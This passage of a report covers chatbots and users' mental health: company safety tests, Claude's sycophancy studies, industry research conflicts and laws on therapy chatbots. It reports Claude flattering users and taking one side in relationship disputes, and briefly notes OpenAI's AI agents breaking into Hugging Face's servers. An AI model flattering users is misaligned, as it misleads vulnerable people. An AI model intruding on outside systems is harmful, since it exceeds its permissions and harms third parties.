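A correction can also make a model worse at something else. On a test of 4,000 factual questions, the October version gave a wrong answer 52% of the time, compared with 49% for the August version. That small increase is worth accepting if the new replies keep people safe, but OpenAI measured only the replies. In one of its examples, a person believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The improved model tells the person that this isn't possible, offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a professional, but OpenAI doesn't report how many such people then contacted one.

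OpenAI also made crisis hotlines easier to reach and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, and did so with GPT-5.1 the following month. These tests should make it harder for a later update to undo the improvement unnoticed. The weekly shares will be less useful for following trends because OpenAI expects to keep changing its definitions and methods, and a rise could come from better detection.

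### Fewer flattering replies from Claude

In late 2025, Anthropic reported how often its models responded appropriately to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Its tests show how much that rate depends on the length of the conversation.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| A longer simulated conversation | 56% | 86% |
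| A real conversation with an older model, which had sometimes responded badly | 36% | 91% |

The two models looked almost equally safe when judged only on single messages. For the last test, Anthropic gave each model part of a real conversation as if the model had written the earlier replies. This makes it harder for the model to change direction, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written.

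In spring 2026 Anthropic used conversation logs to find where Claude was most sycophantic. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) started with a million conversations, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which someone wanted advice about their own life. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Typically, it agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side of the story, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. It was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user had pushed back.

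Anthropic chose to work on conversations about relationships, the subject with the most sycophantic conversations in total. It wrote artificial scenarios in which users argued with Claude or gave it a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic then tested the next models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved on other subjects.

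This is a good example of research on users changing a product within weeks. Anthropic does not credit the new training with the whole improvement, since much else changes between models. It could have isolated the effect by training two otherwise identical models, one with the scenarios and one without, though that would have cost more.

Claude's replies in everyday use also seem to have improved. 虎嗅网 reports that in Anthropic's wellbeing study, 8% of women's conversations in the spring contained a clearly sycophantic reply, compared with 2.6% of men's. By September the figures were 1% and 0.5%. Much of the gap between women and men came from what they talked about. Averaged per user, the gap fell from 6.1 percentage points to 2.3 once Anthropic accounted for the type of conversation. A change in topics could also explain part of the fall over time, if people brought Claude fewer quarrels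 in September than in spring. Anthropic attributes only part of the improvement to its own work.

Reducing flattery won't prevent every harm. Anthropic says its safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time, so they can miss a pattern that builds up over weeks. Each of Nadia's evening chats might look harmless on its own. Tracking her account over time could reveal that she had stopped mentioning her colleagues, but many people would dislike a company monitoring them this way.

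### What users like and what is good for them

A company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot has to decide how much weight to give their approval. Anthropic tested whether its models could recover from old conversations that may have become sycophantic. Haiku 4.5, which it had trained to push back more, corrected course 37% of the time, but testers sometimes found the pushback excessive. Opus 4.5, trained to push back less, corrected course only 10% of the time. Anthropic calls this a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. But Opus 4.5 scored far better on sycophancy than Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations, so a company could make the same model look good or bad by choosing which test to publish.

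Better training data would help only if it captured more than the user's first reaction. The Decoder notes in its report on Anthropic's disempowerment study that ordinary training may not protect people's long-term autonomy if preference data mainly records short-term satisfaction.

Time spent has a similar weakness. In August 2025 OpenAI said it cared less about how long people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they get done what they came for, and that it also looks at whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly. This is better than counting minutes, but Nadia comes back every evening and would count as a success whether the chatbot was helping her settle in or keeping her at home. Even a reply that OpenAI published as a model of good behaviour has a bit of this problem. In it, ChatGPT tells someone who prefers talking to AI that they deserve connection with other people, then asks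 what makes talking to it feel easier. A counsellor might ask the same question, but it also keeps the conversation going.

In July 2026 Anthropic launched Reflect, a feature that gives users more information about their own habits. Bonifacic (2026), in *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*, compares it to a mix of Spotify's yearly listening summary and a phone's screen-time tool. Reflect shows people what they discuss with Claude and when, and lets them set quiet hours and break reminders, according to InternetUA's *Дзеркало звичок. У Claude з’явилася функція Reflect із персональною статистикою користування* (2026). It occasionally shows them a question, such as what they would like to keep doing themselves even if Claude is faster. It also suggests ways to use Claude more efficiently, which may make people rely on Claude more. At launch it didn't show how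 much time they had spent, though Anthropic planned to add that.

Reflect fits Anthropic's finding that people who use AI deliberately tend to report higher wellbeing, but nobody has shown that Reflect makes anyone more deliberate. The people who open a page about their habits and set quiet hours probably already think about how they use AI. In the wellbeing study, 38% of people said in March that they sometimes used AI out of habit. 虎嗅网 reports that people became less likely between March and September to say that they controlled how much they used it, even though Reflect came out in between. Many of them may never have opened Reflect, so this doesn't show that it failed. Anthropic could test its effect by showing it to a random half of users and asking both halves the same questions six months later.

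Companies could also ask people to rate advice again a month later, when its consequences have begun to appear. Suppose that 80% of people approve of one version's advice on the day and 60% are still glad of it a month later, while for another version the figures are 74% and 68%. A company relying on an ordinary A/B test of same-day ratings would choose the first version, even though more people were glad of the second version's advice after a month. Some people won't answer the second time, and those who took on a false belief may still be glad of the advice, so the company would also need reviewers to check a sample of it.

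## Who does the research, and who can check it

OpenAI and Anthropic hold the conversation data, choose most of the research questions, decide what to publish, and make money from the products they are studying. If a company finds that its chatbot makes people lonelier, publishing the result could drive away customers and give lawyers evidence to use against the company.

Medicine has had this conflict of interest for decades. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies were about 27% more likely to report favourable results when the manufacturer paid for them. The manufacturer-funded studies were generally no worse at things like randomisation, but a company can still tilt the result of a well-run trial through its choice of comparison, for example by testing a therapy chatbot against a waiting list.

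The companies can reply that nobody else can so easily link what people do with a chatbot to how they fare. They have also published unflattering results, such as Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships. This counts in their favour, but outsiders see only the bad results that a company releases, so they can't tell whether it has withheld others.

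### Disputes over research at OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, an economist who co-wrote OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, left the company in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a report in WIRED, says his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. At least one other member of the economics team also left. Unnamed sources told WIRED that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing work on economic harms such as job losses.

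OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Aaron Chatterji as chief economist. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that because it also puts AI into the world, it is expected to "take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should fix the problems it finds, or that it should withhold bad news until it has a solution. The second reading could delay a finding that AI is reducing junior hiring, because the economist who made it may not have a solution.

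Miles Brundage made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in October 2024, saying it had become hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its economic researchers under Chatterji. These complaints are consistent with each other, but eWeek doesn't identify a finished study that OpenAI refused to release, so we can't easily tell suppression from ordinary editorial caution. The Estonian school study should be a better test, because OpenAI committed to publishing the findings before knowing what they were.

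A more public dispute began on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three safety researchers. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

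The table gives the researchers' side, taken from their social media posts and their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher was given | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | the way Korbak communicated with METR | talking to METR was the job |
| Mikita Balesni | speaking too much to outside safety organisations | managers knew about the work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
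| Jasmine Wang | opening an executive's email | Wang had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations (Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

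Employers often keep such details private, so OpenAI's silence doesn't show that its account is false, but it prevents anyone from checking that account. Both sides could also be partly right. Someone can share too much with an auditor while trying in good faith to do their job, especially if OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation, as the letter claims.

The three worked on keeping AI under human control, not on how chatbots affect users. But a colleague who studies loneliness might now hesitate before calling a university psychologist about a worrying result. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, and OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations. Written rules would take very little effort to produce and would make the next dispute of this kind much easier to judge.

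### Facebook's research on teenagers

In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, made thousands of the company's internal documents public. One slide said that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who had already reported such issues. If 30% of girls had reported them, for example, one in three of those would be only 10% of all girls. If Facebook had published the research itself, outsiders could have made that correction before the figure became famous.

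The company, now called Meta, had also run an experiment with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020, in a study code-named Project Mercury. It found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Court filings by American school districts allege that Meta then shut down the research and didn't publish it, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

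A Meta spokesperson, quoted by LegalReader, replied that the study was a pilot to see whether researchers could keep participants' expectations from influencing their answers. He said Meta stopped the study because they couldn't.

Meta's objection is reasonable, but an inconclusive pilot should lead to a better study and still be published. The trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks has the same weakness, but Zhao and colleagues published it, so readers can judge how much the weakness matters.

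In August 2026, American states accused Meta in court of hiding research on teenagers (The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). Meta soon settled with 47 states, agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures, which ended the trial (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The settlement doesn't establish that Meta hid any research.

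AI companies could conclude from this that they should publish bad results early, or that they shouldn't look for them at all. A company that never studies whether its chatbot makes people lonely has no embarrassing documents on the question to hand over. Relying on companies to study themselves is therefore risky even if they never suppress a finding.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

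In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts.

Anthropic's 2026 pilot let three outside groups study Claude's users: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company chose them for their expertise and because it already knew and trusted them. This is sensible for a pilot, but a permanent programme would need open applications so that the company's critics could also take part.

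Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation in a sample, such as whether Claude pushed back on the user. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection of conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then ran them on about 250,000 conversations per group, checked every category in the results by hand, and sent the groups descriptions and counts but no conversations. It paid for all these runs. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how they described its method.

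The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. The Oxford group's early results link Claude's warmth to more positive users, though positive users may make Claude warmer. When Anthropic reported on the pilot, Oxford and METR were still finishing their write-ups.

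Under their contracts, the groups could publish findings that Anthropic disliked, but the company controlled what they saw. It withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories, covering about 3% to 4% of conversations, mainly to avoid explaining how people had got around its safeguards. It also removed one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories. The decision was probably fair, but Oxford couldn't check it without access to the conversations.

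The wording of researchers' questions matters a lot because Claude will answer almost any question it is asked. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault in all of them. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups had to do most of their revising on WildChat, where people use chatbots more casually, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations.

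Protecting users' privacy also makes research harder. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results, and they failed. They did link one category to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each category, which will make rare harms even harder to find.

The biggest limitation for studying long-run effects is that none of the groups could follow a person over time. Each study used its own random sample from April and May 2026, and Anthropic relies partly on keeping those samples separate to protect privacy. It says it would need to reconsider the risks before supporting research that tracks people over time. One option is to ask several thousand users for consent and let outside researchers analyse their linked records on a secure computer, with staff checking only what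 leaves it. National statistics offices already do this with tax records. It would be slow and expensive, but it could show what happens to people like Nadia.

### Registering plans in advance

Researchers register a study by publishing its question, main outcome, sample size and planned analysis before they see the results. If a company measures loneliness on five scales at three dates, it has 15 results to choose from. Even if its chatbot has no effect on loneliness, there is almost a one-in-three chance that at least one result will show a statistically significant benefit, assuming the results are unrelated. In practice similar scales move together, so the chance would be lower. Registering the study commits the company to one of the 15 as its main outcome.

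Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of those published before 2000, when registration became standard, 57% found a significant benefit, compared with 8% of later ones. Other things also changed, including the treatments, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

Registration also reveals studies that disappear. If Meta had registered Project Mercury, anyone could have asked in 2021 what had happened to it. Registration works less well for studies of conversation logs, because a company can look at the data first and register its prediction afterwards. Registering before the sampling period begins would solve this. The paperwork takes a few days, and companies worried about revealing a new product can use a registry that keeps plans private for a fixed time.

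### Data from users and public panels

Users can share their chats with researchers without waiting for a company's permission. ChatGPT and Claude both let people download their conversations, and EU law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. A user could give a university a year of chats and fill in its questionnaires. The university could also combine that user's records from several chatbots, which no single company can do.

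But many people will refuse to share their chats. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, only about half of the participants shared their ChatGPT records, and people with the most private conversations may be the least willing to. Downloads also omit chats that users have deleted. And Nadia's chats mention her colleague Priya, who never agreed to take part, so the university would have to remove other people's details. Companies can help with donation too. Anthropic may share answers from its user interviews with outside researchers, depending on each participant's choices.

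A publicly funded panel could recruit people at random from the whole population, including those who avoid chatbots or have given them up. Adding questions to an existing panel would be cheapest. Britain's Understanding Society has surveyed the same households every year since 2009, so for many of its members it has records of how they were doing long before ChatGPT. For someone like Nadia, it might have loneliness scores from before she moved to the city.

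Panel members estimate their own chatbot use, often badly, and a yearly questionnaire can miss a habit that lasts four months. Donated conversations from some members would help with both problems. A new panel that paid 10,000 people £20 for each of two questionnaires a year would spend £400,000 a year on payments alone. It would also be too small to study rare harms, since only two or three members would be likely to develop psychosis for the first time in any year.

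### A legal right to data

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services that the European Commission has formally designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their work must concern a risk to society, which can include serious harm to people's mental or physical wellbeing. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets, but a regulator decides.

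The Act wasn't written with chatbots in mind, but it can cover a chatbot inside a designated platform. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into how X, a designated social network, had deployed Grok. A stand-alone chatbot comes under the access rules only if the Commission designates it, most plausibly as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. But if the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI could argue that the designation doesn't cover a user's nightly chats about loneliness.

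Enforcement is also slow. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, two years after opening the case. A chatbot company could replace its models several times in that period.

### Four questions about a company study

The table gives four questions to ask about any study that a chatbot company runs or pays for, with Anthropic's pilot as an example.

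| Question | Reassuring answer | Anthropic's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the question? | researchers with nothing to gain from the answer | the outside groups, with technical help from Anthropic |
| Did the researchers register their plan? | yes, publicly, before seeing any data | they submitted their plans to Anthropic, which is weaker |
| Who held the data? | the researchers, or an independent body | Anthropic |
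| Could the authors publish against the company's wishes? | yes, under a written contract | yes, subject to review for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and misuse |

A study with bad answers to all four questions can still be correct, so readers should also consider which result the company would have preferred. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate how often Claude flatters people about their relationships. Its finding that time spent on Claude is almost unrelated to wellbeing suits the company much better, so outside researchers should try to repeat that one first.

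## How law treats medical and therapy chatbots

In the United States, whether a chatbot is a medical device depends mostly on what its maker intends it for, not on how people use it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, and it can require evidence that they are safe and effective before they go on sale. A company therefore has to deal with the FDA if it sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but may not have to if its general-purpose chatbot has the same conversation.

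Martin, another invented example, has been depressed since his divorce. Every night for a year he asks a general-purpose chatbot for help, and it takes him through exercises a therapist might use. He hasn't told a doctor. He never mentions suicide, the chatbot never claims to be a therapist, and he is no better at the end of the year.

### Three products under one test

Intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. The maker's words, the product's design and the way the maker distributes it can all show that intent, according to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). A company therefore can't escape regulation just by adding a disclaimer to an app it designed to treat depression.

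| Product | What its maker says it is for | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | treating major depression | a device that needs FDA authorisation |
| Wellness app with a chatbot | managing stress | not a device, or one the FDA leaves alone |
| General-purpose chatbot | any task | probably not a device |

The wellness app could belong to either of two groups. The first is software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, which Congress has excluded from the definition of a device. The second is software that is legally a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules because the risk is low. One example is an app that gives people with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" to use when they feel anxious.

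General-purpose chatbots are the hardest to classify. A company can truthfully say that it sells a tool for any task and tells people to see a doctor. But OpenAI also knows that over a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, and it has worked with clinicians to improve ChatGPT's replies. If the FDA treated that work as proof that OpenAI intends ChatGPT to treat people, companies would have a reason to stop such work. A feature that reads a user's medical records and comments on them is much closer to being a medical device.

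### The FDA's January 2026 guidance

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), updated on 6 January, lets a company claim that its wellness app helps people relax or manage stress. The company can also claim that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with anxiety. But if it claims that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the policy no longer protects it. Few users would notice the difference between those last two claims, but it can determine whether the company has to run a clinical trial.

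A wellness product must also be low risk. It can't pierce the skin, be an implant, or use a technology that may endanger people unless specific controls are in place. A chatbot that talks to people with suicidal thoughts could count as such a technology, but the FDA's examples are things like lasers and sunlamps. The FDA also expects a product's labelling and promotion to stay within its wellness purpose. This is easier to check for a breathing exercise than for a stress chatbot, which writes new text for every user and might tell one of them that she has panic disorder.

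The other guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January, concerns software for health professionals. Such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works from ordinary medical information.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional check the reasons for them.

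A program that suggests antidepressants to a psychiatrist and explains why could meet all four. If it gave the same advice directly to Martin, it would fail the last two, because he isn't a professional. The FDA confirms that its device policies still apply to software meant for patients. But even without this exemption, the FDA would still have to show that a chatbot's maker intended it for a medical purpose before it counted as a device.

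### The advisory committee's imaginary device

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts about mental health devices that use generative AI. The chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The questions were therefore about a hypothetical product, although several public speakers raised general-purpose chatbots.

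In the FDA's scenario, a patient with major depression has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software. A doctor prescribes a chatbot that imitates a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The chatbot is for adults aged 22 and over who aren't in therapy.

The committee thought such a device could reach people who now get no help, particularly in rural areas. It said a doctor should examine the patient for physical causes of the symptoms before prescribing the device, and agree on a plan in case the symptoms get worse. For trials, members wanted a stronger comparison than a waiting list, few exclusions, and measures of how well patients function in addition to symptom scores. They also wanted researchers to count the dangerous situations the device missed.

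According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted makers to monitor their chatbots after release for changes in the model's performance, excessive use, and drift from the intended use. It also wanted labels to say that the user is talking to an AI and to warn against overuse.

The FDA then made the imaginary device riskier in three steps. First, people with a diagnosis could buy it without a prescription. Committee members would consider this only for mild depression, with strong evidence and a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis. Next, the device itself would diagnose depression, which members thought current AI couldn't do reliably, partly because it would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts. The final version, which the committee considered the riskiest, would diagnose and treat several conditions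 related to sadness in people who had never seen a professional about them.

Martin's use is very close to the last version, since he has no diagnosis, no doctor is involved, and he decides what to discuss. But the committee's advice doesn't apply, because he uses a general-purpose chatbot.

### What the FDA has done since

In September 2026, the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries, and none was a generative AI product for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page published by an app maker. In July the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but it isn't conversational AI.

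In December 2025 the FDA cleared a diabetes app from UpDoc. The company says the app is the first cleared medical software in which patients talk to a large language model. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor, and the language model handles only the conversation. That separation would be hard to copy in therapy because the conversation is the treatment.

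The FDA took two public steps in August 2026, although Moen writes that it took no public action after the committee met. On 18 August the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no rules. The paper proposes judging risk by how much the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and by how bad the consequences of an error would be. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper doesn't settle which AI products count as devices.

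The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. Formal guidance could still take years. Covington notes that the main guidance on AI devices came years after the FDA's first discussion paper in 2019.

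In the other step, the FDA let an AI therapy service reach patients without authorising it. The agency's TEMPO pilot lets selected companies sell their products without first getting authorisation while they collect data on real patients. In August the FDA admitted the London company Limbic to the pilot, MedTech Dive reports. Limbic's service, Unpacked, provides cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety or depression in 20-minute phone calls with an AI voice. It serves people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

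Licensed clinicians supervise every patient, receive safety alerts and can take over, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026). Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders. Providers must also get enhanced consent from patients, which includes telling them the device is part of a pilot, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

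The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says the agency has not yet evaluated whether the pilot's devices work. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through the FDA, nonetheless infers that the agency found the clinical evidence sufficient to put Unpacked on the market, which may be true of the evidence for its safety.

Limbic's best published evidence comes from single sessions with 227 volunteers. Clinicians who didn't know who or what had led each session rated the quality of the conversation higher for Limbic's system than for either human therapists or ordinary language models. Nobody tested whether the sessions relieved depression.

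The human supervision matters because Limbic's detector of risky messages makes mistakes. It scored 0.69 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. If it had as many missed cases as false alarms, it would miss about three in ten risky messages, though other safeguards may catch some of those.

### State bans on AI therapy

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need a client's written consent before using it with recorded or transcribed sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions, or communicate with clients therapeutically. After a hearing, the state can impose fines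 of up to $10,000 per violation.

On this wording, Illinois would forbid Unpacked even if a licensed clinician supervised every call, because the AI talks directly to the client. The law has no exception for FDA pilots or FDA-authorised devices. A company could argue that federal law overrides the state ban, but that argument would be weaker for a device the FDA hasn't reviewed for effectiveness.

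It is less clear whether the ban covers Martin's chatbot. The law defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, which could describe his nightly sessions. But it exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and the chatbot's maker would surely argue that the exemption covers its product. A regulator could answer that a chatbot responding to Martin's own troubles is very different from a self-help book.

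Published counts of state bans differ partly because the laws forbid different things. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Steptoe's July summary mentions only Illinois and Rhode Island. Nevada's 2025 law forbids companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, and from offering one they have specifically programmed to provide it. A company with a general-purpose chatbot could easily comply without changing the chatbot's conversations with Martin. Utah chose not to ban mental health chatbots, but its 2025 law requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data.

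Anyone checking whether a product is legal in a particular state should read the statute, starting with its definition of therapy and its exceptions.

### Notices and crisis plans

California and New York regulate chatbots that act as companions, whether or not anyone calls them therapists. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which probably includes the big general-purpose chatbots. It exempts some systems, such as customer service bots.

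Companies must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published plan for responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring people to crisis services. If a company knows a user is a child, it must remind the child every three hours to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and also requires a crisis plan. Companies must tell users at the start of a conversation that they aren't talking to a human, though they need not do this more than once a day. If the conversation continues, they must repeat the reminder every three hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up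 a personal dialogue. A company might avoid the law by having its chatbot wait for the user to raise emotional subjects.

If the New York law applies to Martin's chatbot, it will remind him 365 times in a year that it isn't human, which he already knows. If he became suicidal, the crisis plans would be much more valuable to him. None of these duties would lead anyone to notice that the exercises aren't helping.

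### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah can relax its rules for an AI company that agrees to specific safeguards. It first let one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Physician review becomes less strict as the pilot grows.

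| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | checks a weekly sample |

By the rule of three, if no serious error occurs in 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be about 0.6%. Such rates may be acceptable for skin creams but would be far too high for a treatment that could kill someone, so the number of patients at each stage should depend on how bad an error could be.

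The same scheme would also work less well for therapy. A physician can quickly see whether an acne cream suits the patient's skin and medical history. The transcript of a session with a depressed man may read well even if the session did nothing for him, so a reviewer would also need his symptom scores some weeks later. A pilot could require those scores each time before loosening review.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the courts

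The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions to explain how they test for harm, especially to children and teenagers. That inquiry is a study and need not lead to penalties. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

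The FTC can act against a company without showing that its chatbot is a medical device. If a company promised without evidence that its chatbot relieves depression, the FTC could challenge the claim. But Martin's chatbot came with no such promise, so the agency would have to argue that the company treated him unfairly, for example by designing the product to keep him coming back while knowing that it harmed people like him.

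States can also apply existing laws to chatbots. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence. The state alleges that the company's chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number, Steptoe reports.

Families have sued chatbot companies over deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech at that stage. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

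The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility. By July 2026 a dozen suits over suicides and other mental health harms linked to ChatGPT had become a single proceeding in San Francisco Superior Court, according to Steptoe. One judge can handle the questions the cases share, such as what OpenAI knew about the risks, but each family still has to show what happened in its own case.

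Martin would find it hard to win a lawsuit. He would have to show that the chatbot was defective or that its maker was careless, and that this left him worse off than he would have been otherwise. A year of unchanged depression is a real loss if he would have seen a therapist during that time, but he may well not have seen one.

### Europe, Britain and China

Whether EU medical device law applies also depends on the purpose the maker states in its labels, instructions and promotional material. A therapy chatbot is a medical device, and software that informs treatment decisions generally needs certification from an independent body. As in the United States, the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can avoid these rules by making no medical claims.

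The EU's AI Act covers more than medical and therapy chatbots. It forbids AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, companies must also make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. The Act's extra duties for high-risk AI will cover many medical devices, but the EU has moved to delay those duties until August 2028.

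A new EU directive on product liability could matter more to injured users. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product and medically recognised psychological harm as damage. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, though the company can try to prove otherwise. The directive would help someone whose condition got worse, but probably not Martin, whose condition didn't change.

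Britain's medicines regulator published guidance on digital mental health products in 2025. The regulator, too, looks first at a product's intended purpose, then at whether the software does enough to count as a medical device. Makers of many lower-risk devices can declare their own compliance. In February 2026 the government said it would make all chatbot providers follow the illegal-content rules of the Online Safety Act. Those rules could cover a chatbot that encourages suicide but not one that gives useless advice.

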